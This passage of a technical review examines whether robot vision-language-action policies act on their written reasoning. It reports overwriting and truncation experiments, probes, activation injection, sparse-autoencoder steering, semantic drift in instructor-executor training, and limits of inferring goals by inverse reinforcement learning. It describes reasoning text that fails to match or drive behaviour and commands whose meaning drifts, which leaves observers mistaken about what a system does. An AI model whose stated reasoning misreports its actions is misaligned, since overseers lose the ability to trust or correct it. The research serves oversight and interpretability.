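Repeatedly overwriting text during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker test that needs only the finished text. They check whether the description is consistent with the picture, the justification with the description, the decision with the justification, and the path with both the decision and the justification. They prove that a policy that meets the causal definition will pass this test if the judge of consistency is perfect.

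Inconsistent text is evidence that a policy doesn't act on what it writes, but a policy can also write consistent text without acting on it. One part of the network might compute the path from the picture while another only describes that path in words. All five pairs could then match, yet overwriting the text wouldn't change the path.

### Overwriting the text

Trinh and colleagues did the overwriting on DeepThinkVLA, using LIBERO's Goal suite, in which all ten tasks share one scene. A program replaced each object's name with the name of another object in the benchmark, so "turn on the stove" became, for instance, "turn on the cream cheese box". They replaced the names in either the instruction or the written reasoning, ran 600 episodes in each condition, and scored every episode on the original task.

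| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Generated by the policy, then altered | 76.5% |
| Altered | Generated from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered | Replaced with text generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the policy starts from the same scenes with the same altered instruction, and only the reasoning differs. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks. The policy couldn't have inferred the original goal from the scene, which fits the other nine tasks equally well, or from the instruction, which named the wrong object, so the goal must have reached the action through the reasoning text.

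Success still fell 38.0 points short of the unaltered runs. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points, because they thought the reasoning carried nearly all the information about which object to act on. The larger shortfall has several possible explanations. The altered instruction may influence the action without going through the reasoning. Two conflicting texts may disrupt the network, whichever one it relies on more. The procedure for inserting text may also have lowered success somewhat, since it duplicated the markers around the reasoning. The researchers compared this procedure with normal operation at only one moment of one task.

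The average gain of 47.8 points also combines two effects, because the replacement both removed wrong text and supplied correct text. Running the altered instruction with no reasoning would separate them. The gain varied widely across tasks. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10%.

The second row of the table matters most to someone who reads the text to predict what the robot will do. The reasoning named the wrong objects throughout, but the robot still completed the instructed task in about three episodes out of four. In those episodes, anyone who relied on the text would have predicted the wrong behavior. In LIBERO's Long suite, where the scene largely fixes the task, an earlier run with the same alteration lowered success by only 4.7 points. So the same policy's text can help determine its action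 in one scene and hardly affect it in another.

A policy may be more likely to follow altered reasoning text when the object named in the text is present. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes of the stove task with altered reasoning. In three, the text named an object that wasn't there, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot moved toward it. Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern. GraspVLA, a policy from the earlier work that Trinh and colleagues review, followed its text far more closely. When its reasoning and its instruction were for different tasks, it completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the instructed task in none.

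### Cutting the text short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measure dependence on the text in a cheaper way. They stop the reasoning after its first i pieces, force the policy to produce an action Aᵢ at that point, and compare it with the action A that follows the complete text:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁.

This measure, called action faithfulness, is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. A large value means the remaining text would have changed the action.

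When Duan and colleagues removed all of the reasoning on LIBERO, the value was notably low. By this measure, the policy acted much the same with no text as with all of it. They suggest the policy inherited this from OpenVLA, the model they built on, which had learned to act without reasoning.

High values are harder to interpret, because a policy trained only on complete reasoning may change its action just because the reasoning is unfinished. Trinh and colleagues instead replaced one object's name with another, which is a better test of whether the content matters because the format stays the same.

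*Fast ECoT* is mainly about speed, but the way it saves time creates another difficulty for anyone reading the text. The original method took about five seconds per step on the hardware used in the paper. Fast ECoT generates the action and all the pieces of text at once, each using text from the previous step. In its fastest version, the action takes about 0.7 seconds and the text updates in the background. Average success on LIBERO rose from 70.3% to 77.5% with this version. But each action now depends on text at least one step older than the text that appears alongside it. The plan changes by only about 8% per step on average, so an old plan is usually good enough. Object positions can change much faster, so a useful log would have to record which version of the text each action used.

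### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves Alpamayo's reasoning as well as its driving. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the text the model wrote before and after that training, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the recorded path.

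Foutter and colleagues call the link between better text and better paths weak and inconclusive. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator judged the later text to be better, but paths also improved where both texts were about equally good and neither fitted the scene, and in some cases where the earlier text was better.

That reading seems fair, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger one. Two hundred scenes split into several categories leave few in each. A better path with unchanged text doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful, since "slow down for the cyclist" fits both a clumsy braking curve and a smooth one. The evaluation also only compared texts and paths, without replacing the text to see whether the path changed.

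They then tried to train consistency directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the five pairs in many examples as consistent or inconsistent, and its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce the labels and used its scores as an extra reward for their own driving planner, trained on American roads. The table shows results on about 20,000 German scenes.

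| Reward in further training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent | Decision fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% |

Rewarding the path alone made the text more consistent, so better driving and better text often go together. Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 points but slightly increased the path error. Nearly four in ten texts still had at least one mismatch. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the final test, so part of the gain may come from the planner fitting Gemini's particular judgements.

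A smaller experiment comes closer to a causal test, though it changes the image instead of the text. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. With the Pinocchio-trained planner, the path responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%) and the text did so in 12 (18.2%), but both responded and agreed with each other in only 5 (7.6%). Independent responses would have coincided in about four scenes, so the overlap is little evidence that one produced the other. However, the count of five is strict because it also requires the text to attribute the manoeuvre to the hazard.

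For Alpamayo 1.5 the joint figure was 4.6%, or about three scenes. The researchers describe their planner as 1.6 times as good on this measure, a difference of two scenes. In one of Alpamayo's failures, the text described the car yielding to a cyclist, but the path had the car steer without slowing down.

### Text that helps in training and then disappears

Learning to generate reasoning can improve a policy even if it generates none when it acts. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents such a policy, ERVLA. It is trained with reasoning dropout, in which a signal in each training example switches the reasoning on or off at random. At run time, the robot acts with the reasoning switched off.

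ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, against 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. On VLABench, a harder benchmark, the figures were 53.2% and 40.9%. Learning to predict text about objects and movements probably leaves the network with internal representations useful for acting. This weakens one argument for visible reasoning. When a policy improves after learning to reason in text, as the one by Zawalski and colleagues did, some of the improvement may come from the training rather than from the text it writes at run time.

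The study also compared kinds of text, using a policy that does generate its reasoning before it acts. Without any reasoning, this policy succeeded on 19.0% of VLABench tasks. Descriptions of the next movement added 4.1 points, and the gripper's future path as image coordinates added 4.8. The goal, the plan, the current subtask and the explanation each lowered success slightly when used alone. All kinds together added 8.2 points, so the higher-level text may help when combined with the rest. But the text that helped most on its own nearly restated the action, while a person who wants to know why the robot is moving would look first at the goal and the explanation.

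In normal operation, ERVLA writes no reasoning for an observer to inspect. An operator could switch the reasoning back on, but the network has learned to act without it. Trinh and colleagues cite research in which language models had to write out their reasoning when they couldn't solve the task otherwise. A robot that can already do the task from the picture and the instruction doesn't have to, so there is no assurance that its text contains the reasoning behind its action.

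### When the words change their meaning

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy will be consistent, but they assume that words keep their ordinary meanings inside the policy. A car that turned left whenever its text contained "turn right" could fully satisfy the causal definition of faithfulness, since overwriting the text would change the turn every time. Training can produce this change in meaning, called semantic drift, when one module instructs another and both learn from the same reward.

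Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse it with a small game. An instructor observes a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor receives only the message and presses a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends only on the shape and the button. Let i be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and e the probability that the executor presses the button named. If both shapes are equally common and a correct press earns 1, the expected reward is

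J = i e + (1 − i)(1 − e).

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when i and e are both 1, meaning that the instructor and executor both use the button names as in ordinary English. It is also 1 when both are 0, because the instructor then always names the wrong button and the executor always presses the one that wasn't named. The reward therefore gives English no advantage over this reversed code.

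Which of the two emerges depends on the starting values of i and e. Training changes i in proportion to 2e − 1 and e in proportion to 2i − 1. Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English, e = 0.7, but the instructor starts with a poor one, i = 0.2. Then e falls at a rate of 0.6 while i rises at only 0.4, so the executor unlearns its English before the instructor learns any. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever i + e starts below 1.

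Their remedy is to have the executor take instructions from two instructors with different tasks. In the second task, blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square. Suppose both instructors start out the same, for example by sending "push blue" for the triangle and "push red" for the square 80% of the time. Read as English, the first instructor's messages are then wrong as often as the second's are right, so their effects on the executor cancel at first. Each instructor then adapts to the executor's mostly English usage, and both begin to reinforce it. In this simple game, an executor that starts with e above one half never drifts if the two instructors start out alike.

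Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in a strategy game, MiniRTS, where an instructor network picks one of 500 English commands and an executor network controls an army. Both networks first learned from recordings of human players and then trained together to win. After training on one version of the rules, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the command was for swordmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in that version, so the substitution improved the chances of winning. A person reading the commands would have been wrong about which units the army contained, although the commands did influence what the executor built.

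Training on three versions of the rules reduced the drift but didn't remove it. The probability of building something other than the named unit, summed over unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. When Jacob and colleagues paired each executor with an instructor that had only copied human players, the executor trained on three versions won 60.7% of games and the other won 48.4%. That comparison is less convincing, because the first executor was already about 11 points better with its own instructor.

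Training text and action on a shared reward doesn't always cause drift. In the driving experiment, rewarding only the path's accuracy made the stated decision and the path agree more closely. Engineers can also prevent drift in an executor by stopping its training once it has learned ordinary English. Jiang and colleagues did this when they reused one low-level policy, unchanged, under several high-level ones. If both modules keep learning, an inspector can check for drift by sending the executor ordinary commands directly and counting how often it does what the words mean.

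## Can the goal be read from a policy's internal activity?

A policy's actions may not follow its instruction or the plan it writes out. But the network computes every action from its internal activity, so that activity must contain whatever determines the action. If a person could read the goal from that activity, they could check it before the policy acts.

Each layer of a VLA produces an activation vector for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming movement. In π0.5 a vector has 2,048 numbers in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert. Single numbers are hard to interpret, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) attributes to superposition, where the network stores many quantities as overlapping patterns across the same numbers. Researchers therefore look for patterns in whole vectors,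 and then have to check whether the policy uses them.

### Decoding the target with a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes an activation vector x, computes one score for each possible answer c,

score_c = w_c · x + b_c,

and picks the answer with the highest score. A researcher fits the weights w_c and b_c on examples with known answers and tests them on others, while the policy itself stays fixed. High accuracy proves that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't prove that the rest of the network makes any use of it.

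*Encoded but Not in Control* shows how wide that gap can be. The researchers gave counterfactual instructions in LIBERO's Object scenes, such as asking for the milk instead of the ketchup, and in six scenes with a real robot. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 (a VLA from NVIDIA) and two world-action models. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Setting | Policy | Goes for new target | Completes new task | Goes for old target | Completes old task |
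|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The behaviour matches what LIBERO-CF found, but here the researchers also fitted probes to the two VLAs. They paired each of the ten simulated scenes with six possible targets and averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. On held-out examples, the probes identified the newly named target with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after the policy's training on LIBERO. But π0.5 went for a different object in 86.5% of trials, so an inspector who took the probe's output as the robot's goal would usually have expected the wrong object.

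The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because the word "milk" enters the network at the positions the probe reads and all the instructions share one template. In the early layers, the probe therefore has to do little more than recognise a word. The result does rule out one explanation of the failures, that the network loses the new name along the way. A harder and more useful test would be to use the action expert's activations to predict which object the arm is about to grasp, in trials where that differs from the object in the instruction.

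### Between the word and the movement

If the name survives, its influence on the movement must fade somewhere. To look for the place, the researchers took the unfinished activations after each layer and passed them through the policy's own output stage, which normally operates only at the end. This produces a rough movement for every depth of the network. They then computed

D = (1/n) ‖â_new − â_old‖²,

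where â_new and â_old are the rough movements under the new and the old instruction, each made up of n numbers. The picture and the starting noise were the same for both.

In all four policies, naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed the movement least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. So the words reach the part of the network that generates the motion. But D measures only the size of a change, so a gripper that pauses on its way to the ketchup also produces a large D. Each policy's measurements also come from a single successful run.

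Success rates support the same reading. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success at the original tasks nearly as much as omitting the instruction had in tests by Fang and colleagues. When random nouns replaced the object names, success stayed at 96.6% on the Object suite and fell only to 81.5% on Goal. The Goal result is partly an artefact, because the list of nouns to replace didn't include "stove", so "turn on the stove" was unchanged.

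The researchers also examined attention, the operation by which each position in the network collects information from the others. They added up how much the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions each contributed to the action positions. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0.

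I wouldn't read too much into these shares. One word can pick out one of six objects, but steering a gripper to it takes a lot of visual detail. On LIBERO, π0.5's share varied by only about two points, even though replacing the instruction with random sentences lowered its success rate by 86 points on the Goal suite and 14 on Long. The share barely reflects how much the policy depends on the instruction, so it is a poor measure of control.

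In a single but more suggestive example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image. π0.5 grasped the tomato sauce under both instructions. Perhaps the network keeps the new name but fails to connect it to the right object.

Training on robot data may weaken the connection. Before π0.5 was trained on LIBERO, instructions with the same target produced similar activations, whatever the scene. Afterwards, the middle layers grouped instructions by scene. The researchers split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the target could. From the second layer on, training increased the scene's share and reduced the target's share in all 12. We would expect this if the scenes in the training data reveal the task. The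 researchers note that the result is a correlation. Establishing a cause would require altering the activations and observing how the robot's behavior changes.

### Altering what a probe has found

Grant and colleagues ran two such tests on π0.5 with opposite results. In the last layer of the action expert, they identified the 20 of 1,024 numbers that mattered most in a classifier that told four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. They then copied those 20 numbers from a run of one task into a run of another. If those numbers had determined the arm's goal, the arm should have switched tasks. But on three of the five task pairs it still completed its original task every time, and on a fourth it did so in two thirds of runs.

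Their other probes predicted the coming movement and accounted for 97% to 98% of its variation. When they removed the directions those probes used, the robot failed. So the network used the decodable information about the motion but made little use of the decodable information about the goal at the point where they tested it, a difference that high probe accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Features can also match a concept but have little effect on what the policy does. Grant and colleagues picked out internal features that were active in tasks involving a given concept, such as "put" or "open". On LIBERO's Long suite, the top feature for a concept perfectly separated the tasks that use the concept from those that don't. With only ten tasks, this could easily happen by chance. A feature that was on or off at random in each task would match a given split about once in 1,024 tries, and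 each layer has thousands of features. On the Object suite, switching off a feature chosen for its match to a concept left success at 93%, while switching off one chosen because it tracked the motor output lowered success by 14 percentage points.

### Replacing one run's activations with another's

Copying 20 numbers may be too small a change to redirect a robot. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced whole layers, which they call activation injection. They recorded the activations during a successful run of task A. Then they started task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at every time step t overwrote the activations H of chosen layers ℓ:

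H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ).

In the main experiment on π0.5, the researchers overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They reasoned that if those activations represent something like "pick up the cup", the policy could combine them with the new picture and go to wherever the cup is now. If the activations represent a path, the arm would go to where the cup was in scene A.

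Grant and colleagues classified the result by comparing the direction of each action with the actions recorded in normal runs of A and B, and they left out near ties.

| Policy | Episodes | Movement closer to A's | Completes task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

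The figure for π0.5 is the most reliable. It stays at 99.6% when near ties are included, and random activations of the same size produced A's movement no more often than chance. The other policies' figures depend more on the method. X-VLA's falls to 52.8% and GR00T N1.5's to 6.7% when the comparison includes near ties and uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action. SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, alternates between its vision-language model and its action expert, and Grant and colleagues attribute its resistance to this design. But they could overwrite only part of each SmolVLA layer's output, so the intervention was weaker.

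The test was repeated with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. With activations from a block-stacking run injected, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to stack blocks and the injected activations came from the toy task, the arm switched tasks in 18 of 26 trials. The other eight failed because the toy slipped from the gripper. Without injection, the arm did not switch tasks in any of 49 trials.

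Grant and colleagues then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the recorded grasp position and opened it at the recorded release position. If another block was in the old place, the arm picked it up, and if nothing was there, the gripper closed on air. The researchers conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a movement tied to positions in the workspace and not to the object in the instruction. If that describes the policy's goal, "pick up the grey block" is the wrong description of it, because the phrase refers to an object instead of positions.

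The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because of where they injected. After the last layer only a fixed output calculation remains, so scene B has almost no way left to influence the movement. Their own derivation shows this. With the activations overwritten, the action that comes out is

a = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A),

where a_A is the recorded action, and ε_A and ε_B are the random noise that each run started from. On the real arm they reused A's noise, which makes the bracket zero, and so the arm in effect replayed its recorded actions. It would have gone to the old position whatever the earlier layers represented. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

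With a partial injection, the new scene still has some influence. When Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and live activations half and half, 34 of 35 runs still followed task A. But they mixed them at two consecutive layers, which gave task A more than half the weight. At quarter strength, only 4 of 35 runs followed task A, though success at task B fell from 97% to 54%.

The injections show that the last layers specify a particular movement, which is unsurprising in layers so close to the motors. Ordinary runs give better evidence that π0.5 aims at places. When LIBERO-PRO shifted the objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name in fixed scenes, and the gripper's final position did not depend significantly on the name in 220 runs on the Object suite or 180 on the Goal suite.

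### Supplying the goal without a sentence

Further from the motors, the same study has a more hopeful result. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length and then edited the activations of the vision-language model. For π0.5 the edit was

h′ = h + ρ ‖h‖ u,

where h is the activation vector at one word of the instruction, u is a direction of length one and ρ sets the strength. They obtained u by subtracting the average activations under the filler from those under the real instruction. They used LIBERO's Goal suite, where the picture can't supply the goal.

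| Input to π0.5 | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words | 12 of 150 |
| Filler words and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler words and a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler words and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Adding one direction in one early layer is enough to make the policy carry out a task. This shows that the direction has a causal effect on which task the policy carries out, which a probe alone could not show. Similar edits also worked on GR00T N1.5 (93 of 100 episodes), X-VLA (50 of 90) and SmolVLA (26 of 50), although they needed a separate change at each word. They had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language model.

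On π0.5 the edit worked at layers 2 and 5, after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so the instruction seems to have its effect in the early layers. Injections into SmolVLA's two parts suggest that they also play different roles. Foreign activations in the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while foreign activations in the vision-language model tended to make it stall. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose failures. A confident reach to the wrong place would suggest a problem in the action expert, and a failure to commit to any movement would suggest one in the vision-language model.

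An inspector might try to infer a working policy's goal by measuring how strongly each task's direction is present in its activity. None of these studies tried this when the instruction and the familiar scene disagree, which is where it would matter most. The edits were tested only when the instruction was missing, so they never competed with a real one. Grant and colleagues also computed each direction from runs of the same task in the same scene. A direction that restores "put the bowl on the plate" may therefore be a label for one stored movement, and so may the sentence itself.

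### Naming parts nobody thought to look for

With a probe, the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large stock of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. In the version that Grant and colleagues used,

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b,

where h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one, W holds the features, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes SAEs as sets of linear probes without known labels, and warns that their features needn't form a complete list. A person supplies the labels by looking at the moments when a feature is most active.

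*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) drew 120 features at random from π0.5 and OpenVLA and matched 95 of them (79%) to a recognisable event or visual state. But a feature can be easy to describe and still be useless for prediction if it is active in only one training episode. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier to sort the rest by how often, how long and in how many episodes they were active. In one layer of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, 32 of 2,044 features were general. In a version trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of recordings from real robot arms with 1,545 tasks, 104 of 2,046 were general.

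To check their labels, they steered the policy by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as it ran. One feature was normally active just before a grasp, when the gripper was lined up above an object. With that feature strengthened, the arm approached the right object in three simulated tasks but then hovered above it without picking it up. Another feature was active while the arm carried something to its destination. Strengthening it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Steering of this kind shows that a direction can change behaviour in the way its label suggests, but not that the policy normally relies on that direction, since the added amount can exceed anything that occurs in an ordinary run.

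These labels describe phases of a movement. The most general features Swann and colleagues found on LIBERO were active in over 99% of episodes, whatever the object was. Someone watching these features would know that the arm was about to grasp something, but not whether it was the mug or the bowl. They might learn as much from the camera image.

Some features do affect the choice of object. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues also used features to steer which object π0.5 chose on a real arm with the hardware used for the DROID recordings, again with an empty instruction. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues changed π0.5's grasp and choice of object on the same kind of arm (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Their method reads a feature with a linear probe, then makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading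 to a desired value. An inspector would want both steps, because together they measure a quantity and show that it affects the policy's behavior.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) held selected neurons at fixed values. This changed how fast the arm moved and how high it lifted things, both in simulation and on a UR5 arm. Jin and colleagues, whose work Grant and colleagues summarise, suppressed features that were active at particular events, which lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5. Their tests included ALOHA, a two-armed robot. A drop in success shows that the policy needs a feature, but it is weaker evidence that the feature's label is correct, because damaging almost any necessary part would also lower success.

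Another worry is that features can miss what the robot needs even when they leave out only a few per cent of the variation in a policy's activations. Grant and colleagues tested their SAEs by putting the rebuilt vectors back into the running policy. A version that first averaged over the 50 actions of a chunk reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A version that treated each action separately kept success at 81.3%. An inspector should therefore check whether the policy still works when it runs on only the part of its activations that the features describe.

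### Does a language backbone make the parts easier to name?

Language helps in one clear way. Häon and colleagues found their neurons by comparing each neuron's output with the vectors the model uses for words. A neuron whose output is close to the vector for "fast" gets that word as a provisional label. A policy trained without language has no word vectors, so this method can't be used on it.

Such labels are easy to assign, though. Grant and colleagues applied a similar method to the last backbone layer of π0.5 and sorted its 16,384 neurons by the kind of word they were closest to. Motion verbs accounted for 40.3%, gripper states for 18.2%, objects for 17.7%, directions for 13.6% and spatial relations for 7.0%, about 97% in total. When nearly every neuron fits one of five categories that the researchers chose beforehand, the fit is weak evidence about any particular neuron, and only an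 intervention like the one on the UR5 can show which labels are meaningful.

If pretraining on language gives a policy parts that are easy to name, protecting the backbone while the policy learns to move should preserve them. Swann and colleagues compared ordinary training on DROID with knowledge insulation, the method π0.7 uses to keep the action expert's errors from altering the backbone. Their classifier's median estimate of the probability that a feature was general was 0.206 with insulation and between 0.179 and 0.190 without it. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny. The regrouping of π0.5's instructions by scene, described above, is also consistent with this idea.

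None of these studies measures whether people can name more features in a policy trained with language than in one trained without it. Grant and colleagues included ACT, the language-free policy, in their experiments, but injection at the point they chose left its output bit-for-bit identical, and they trained no SAEs on it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses SAEs to compare VLAs with world-action models, but world-action models generally take instructions too.

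The materials for a direct test exist. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* trained two copies of one small policy, one with instructions and one without. Someone could fit SAEs to both copies and ask people to label the features without knowing which copy they came from. They could then compare how many features people labeled in each copy, and how well people could use the labels to predict what each robot did next.

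## Why does behaviour not settle what a policy's goal is?

An inspector who can't find the goal inside the network could try to infer it from what the robot does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues used to learn rewards for household commands, formalises this idea. It starts from a policy, or from recordings of one, and searches for the reward function that the policy is optimising.

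Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Some differences between these rewards never affect what the robot does, while others affect it only somewhere new.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in 2000 Ng and Russell formally stated the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour and acknowledged that its answer isn't unique. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal, including the one the observer has been watching.

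To get any further, the observer has to assume something about how the policy relates to its reward. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)).

Here Q*(s, a) is the largest expected discounted reward that can follow from taking action a in state s, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the better actions. Under the zero reward, all actions have equal value, so this model predicts random movement. If an arm reliably picks up mugs, we can therefore rule out the zero reward.

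A subtler family of rewards survives this assumption. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the added terms sum to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first and last cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the run ends in a state with potential 0, and in an endless run it shrinks towards zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

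Take three states in a line, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state, and the run ends at C. The discount γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering C. Now give the states potentials of 0, 5 and 0:

| Move | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
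| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The best policy still goes straight to C under the altered reward, even though anyone who read the altered column would say that the goal is B and that C is a place to avoid. The policy's return from A is the same under both rewards, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the altered one. Once in B, the agent loses 4 by entering C, but it would lose 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 by staying in B forever.

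Noise in the agent's choices doesn't help the observer tell the two rewards apart here. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), and the noisy model depends only on differences between those values. In B, entering C is better than waiting one step by 0.1 under both rewards, so the agent would make mistakes equally often under either.

### Which differences matter in a new environment

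Skalse and Abate worked out all the rewards that fit a noisily rational policy. Two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, what they call S′-redistribution, or both. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Suppose that pushing a mug leaves it upright half the time and on its side half the time. One reward gives 1 for upright and 0 for on its side, and another gives the reverse, so a push is worth 0.5 under both. If leaving the mug alone is worth 0.4 under both, the best policy pushes it in either case, and watching the policy cannot show which reward it maximises. Now suppose a rubber mat on the table keeps a pushed mug upright nine times in ten. Pushing is then worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second, so the best policy under the second reward leaves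 the mug alone.

Changing the discount has a similar effect on shaped rewards. If γ is lowered to 0.8 in the A-B-C example with the altered rewards, staying in B forever carries a total penalty of 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5. This is less than the penalty of 4 for entering C, so the best policy stops at B. Under the original reward, the best policy would still go to C.

| How two rewards differ | Same environment | New dynamics | New discount |
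|---|---|---|---|
| One is a positive multiple of the other | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution between outcomes | Harmless | Can change the best policy | Harmless |
| They differ only in situations the observer never saw | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |

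The first three rows assume, as Skalse and Abate do, that the observer knows what the policy does in every state. An inferred reward then ranks all policies correctly in the environment it came from. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics or the discount change, even slightly, this can't be guaranteed under any of the standard assumptions about the agent. Rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new setting as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. These are worst-case results, so a particular inferred reward may still transfer well, but an observer can't determine from the old behaviour whether it will.

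The last row matters most for robots, because nobody watches a robot in every possible scene.

### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent is at least roughly good at achieving its goal. Without that assumption, its behaviour is far more ambiguous. A robot arm that knocks a mug off the table every time may be competent, with the goal of clearing the table, or clumsy, with the goal of lifting the mug.

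Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward R into a policy a planner, p. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, if only the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. At least these pairs always fit:

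- the zero reward, with the planner that always produces π;
- a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest.

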